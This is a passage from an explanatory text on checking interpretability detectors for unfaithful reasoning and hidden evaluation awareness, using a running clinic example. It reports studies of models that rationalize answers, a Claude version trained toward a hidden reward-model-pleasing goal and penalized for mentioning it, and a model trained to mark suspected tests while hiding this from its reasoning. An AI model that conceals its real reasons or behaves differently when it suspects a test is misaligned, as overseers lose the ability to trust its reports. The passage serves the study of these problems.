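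Using activations from before the models wrote anything, the probes separated motivated responses from the rest with average AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated responses from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes on activations from the end of the reasoning did better. The comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labeled examples with the same kinds of hint. A stronger or specially trained reader might have found more in the text.

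The labels don't establish what the probes detected, either. Suppose half the questions are easy, so the model resists every wrong hint, and half are hard, so it follows every hint. With four options, an easy question produces one aligned response and no motivated ones, while a hard question produces one aligned response and three motivated ones. A probe that detected only difficulty would score every motivated response higher than the aligned responses to easy questions and the same as the aligned responses to hard ones. Its AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though it detected nothing about the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the switch.

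The label "aligned" is also uncertain. Even if the model would have chosen B because of the patient's kidneys without seeing the senior doctor's preference, it may have relied on that preference when the prompt included it. Comparing the answers with and without the preference can't reveal this, because both are B.

Wang and colleagues used a different kind of label for VERITAS, a detector they published in October 2026. It applies the J-lens throughout a chain of thought and looks for tokens whose directions separated faithful examples from unfaithful ones, such as "provided" and "assess". A logistic regression classifier then labels new chains based on the strength of these tokens and how that strength changes across layers and through the text.

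One of the two benchmarks, BonaFide, contains 1,016 chains that ended in a wrong answer favored by a hint. A chain counts as faithful if it admits relying on the hint, so the label depends on what the text says. In the other, FaithCoT-Bench, expert annotators judged whether each chain was faithful. They agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard, but they could all have been persuaded by the same plausible text.

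The activations also come from a model reading the text. Ten different models wrote the BonaFide chains, and Wang and colleagues ran the finished chains through either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-4B and recorded that model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B had written some of the FaithCoT chains, but most of the activations come from a model that didn't write the chain it was reading. If the clinic ran its model's explanation through a second model, it might learn that the explanation sounds detached from the question, but it wouldn't observe what the first model did when it chose B.

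VERITAS's labels don't come from activations, so it isn't circular in the narrow sense. But it tests whether a reader's activations reflect a judgment about the text, which is weak evidence about the author's computation. Its scores also look less impressive beside those of simpler probes. With Qwen on BonaFide, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains) of 85.2%, and the best simple probe reached 81.9%. One simple probe had a slightly higher AUC than VERITAS (0.898 against 0.883). VERITAS's lead in balanced accuracy may be partly because Wang and colleagues adjusted their own classifier, but not the simple probes, for the shortage of faithful chains.

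### Building in a known truth

Researchers can avoid relying on someone's judgment of the text by creating the fact that a method is supposed to find. They can add an influence to the prompt, as in a hint test, add a vector to the activations, or train a model to have a particular goal or secret.

Anthropic did the last of these with a version of Claude whose hidden goal was to please reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about reward models' odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes and an extra verse after a poem. It then rewarded the model for acting on some of these preferences and penalized it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the preferences that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they kept the messages but removed the conversation format, the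 feature was active in only one.

Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%, so the hidden goal did affect that behavior. The result was less clear when the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Steering against the goal features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the goal wasn't the main cause. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from other routes, and training had apparently also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. Researchers who know that a model has a goal therefore still have to find out how much the goal contributed to each answer.

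### Injected concepts

Researchers can test a model's self-reports by adding a known vector to its activations and comparing what the model reports with what they added. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He added this vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

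To pass, the model had to say that it noticed a thought, identify the concept and stay coherent. It also had to report the thought before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have worked out what had happened by reading its own text.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, concept injected at the best layer and strength | About 20% passed |
| Claude models in public use, nothing injected | No false alarms in 100 trials |
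| Opus 4.1, random vector at a much higher strength | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Opus 4.1, also invited to discuss any concept if it detected nothing | 18% of 50 trials passed |
| Opus 4.1, asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness |

There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. This low rate makes the 20% informative. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and so did models without any training as assistants. In the models without assistant training, the rate of correct reports never exceeded the rate of false alarms.

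Lindsey also tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes. He injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often. The invitation to discuss any concept addressed the possibility that the model claimed to detect a thought only so that it could mention the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, tells the model that half the trials contain an injected thought. A model that always said yes would then be right half the time, so naming the correct concept is much better evidence than saying yes.

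These tests show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, so such reports are not always made up afterward from the visible text. But the model usually fails to report that state, even at the layer and strength that worked best. In one trial with the concept "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. In successful trials, it often added that the thought felt intense or seemed to come from outside, and Lindsey warns that it may have confabulated such details.

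Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. He inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply at a point where it made no sense, and the model then called the word an accident. When he also added a "bread" vector to the model's activations from before the reply, it described the word as intentional. That report apparently depended on the earlier activations, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word.

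The clinic could inject a "senior doctor" concept into its model's activations and test whether the model reports it. Success would show that the model can sometimes report a concept that is active inside it. The clinic would still not know whether the model can report that the doctor's preference, rather than the patient's kidneys, decided its answer.

### A model that marks suspected tests

For evaluation awareness, the known truth has to vary from prompt to prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a November 2026 paper, presents a way to do this. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that adds the symbol § to an answer when it believes it is being tested. They then trained the model to keep the symbol in its answers but leave it, and any mention of tests, out of its reasoning.

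The symbol mostly behaved as intended. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers, and in 94% when the prompt said that the model was in an evaluation. When the prompt said that the model wasn't in an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark in the comparison. But in a simulated workplace where the model could use tools, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the prompt said that it was an evaluation. The researchers think this format differed too much from the training examples. A missing symbol there therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognize the test.

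They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every method on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. The table gives AUCs on four sets of prompts for the best version of each method at the last position before the model started reasoning.

| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
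| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The J-lens had the highest median, but no method was reliable. All of them were close to chance on Triggers, and their ranking changed from one set of prompts to another. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many versions of each method (10 probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens and 18 ways of questioning the oracle) and chose the best after seeing the results. Even the original Qwen model, with no oracle training, reached a median of 0.580 when they chose its best version in the same way.

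A direction that can change whether the model marks a test may be useless for predicting when it will do so. Steering along the direction from one of the weaker probes raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. As a detector, the same probe had a median AUC of 0.485, no better than guessing.

The symbol is also a proxy for the awareness that researchers care about. The model learned to signal its suspicion with this symbol, which gives a detector something definite to predict. A model that never learned such a signal might represent its suspicion differently, and the results for this one model don't show whether that suspicion would be easier or harder to detect.

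### Rare faults and false alarms

Even when a detector performs much better than these, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose the clinic's model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are rationalized, meaning that the senior doctor's preference produced the answer but the explanation gives a medical reason instead. If a probe flags 80% of these and 10% of the other 900, it flags 80 rationalized answers and 90 sound ones, so only 47% of its 170 flags are right.

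In general, if a fraction *r* of answers are rationalized, the probe catches a fraction *c* of them and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{rc}{rc+(1-r)f}$$

The same probe gives very different results as *r* changes.

| Rationalized answers in 1,000 | Right flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
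| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 875 | 700 | About 13 | 98% |

The last row has the same proportion of unfaithful examples as BonaFide. This probe's balanced accuracy would be 85% in every row, since it correctly classifies 80% of rationalized answers and 90% of sound ones. VERITAS scored about the same on BonaFide with Qwen. A clinic that saw 98% of flags confirmed on such a benchmark could find that a much smaller share are confirmed in its own patients' records, where rationalized answers might be much rarer.

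The probe could still be useful to the clinic. Of the 830 answers it doesn't flag, only 20 are rationalized, or 2.4%. Someone who checks the flagged answers first will find most of the rationalized ones with much less work than checking all 1,000. A flag by itself is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify telling a doctor that the model rationalized its answer.

### Why two readings of one activation can share an error

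The clinic might try to improve on 47% by adding a second detector, such as an activation oracle, and counting an answer as rationalized only if both flag it. If the oracle had the same error rates as the probe and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would also flag 64 of the 80 rationalized answers and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 73 answers flagged by both, 88% would be rationalized. But if both tools responded to the same misleading cue, they could flag the same 170 answers, and still only 47% of those would be rationalized.

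The BBH results in the November paper show how such a cue can arise. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the § symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The probe, the J-lens and the oracle all used activations that could encode this word. If all three methods had agreed on BBH, they would have seemed to give three confirmations that the model recognized a test, even though all three might have been detecting the first word. The researchers therefore advise against generalizing from the BBH scores.

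Tools that use the same activations can also identify the content correctly but be wrong in the same way about its role in producing the answer. If the activations in the clinic example contain the senior doctor's preference, a probe may detect it, the J-lens may list "senior" and an oracle may describe it in a sentence, but none of these results would show that the preference changed the answer.

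A second check is more valuable if it would go wrong for different reasons than the first. The clinic could take the 170 flagged prompts, remove the senior doctor's preference and run them again. If an answer changes, that is evidence that the model relied on the preference, provided the clinic allows for answers that change by chance, as in a hint test. This test doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the activations.

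The rerun can still miss the same answers as the probe. If the clinic trained the probe on labels from similar reruns, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, both will tend to miss cases where the kidneys and the doctor's preference were each enough to produce the answer.
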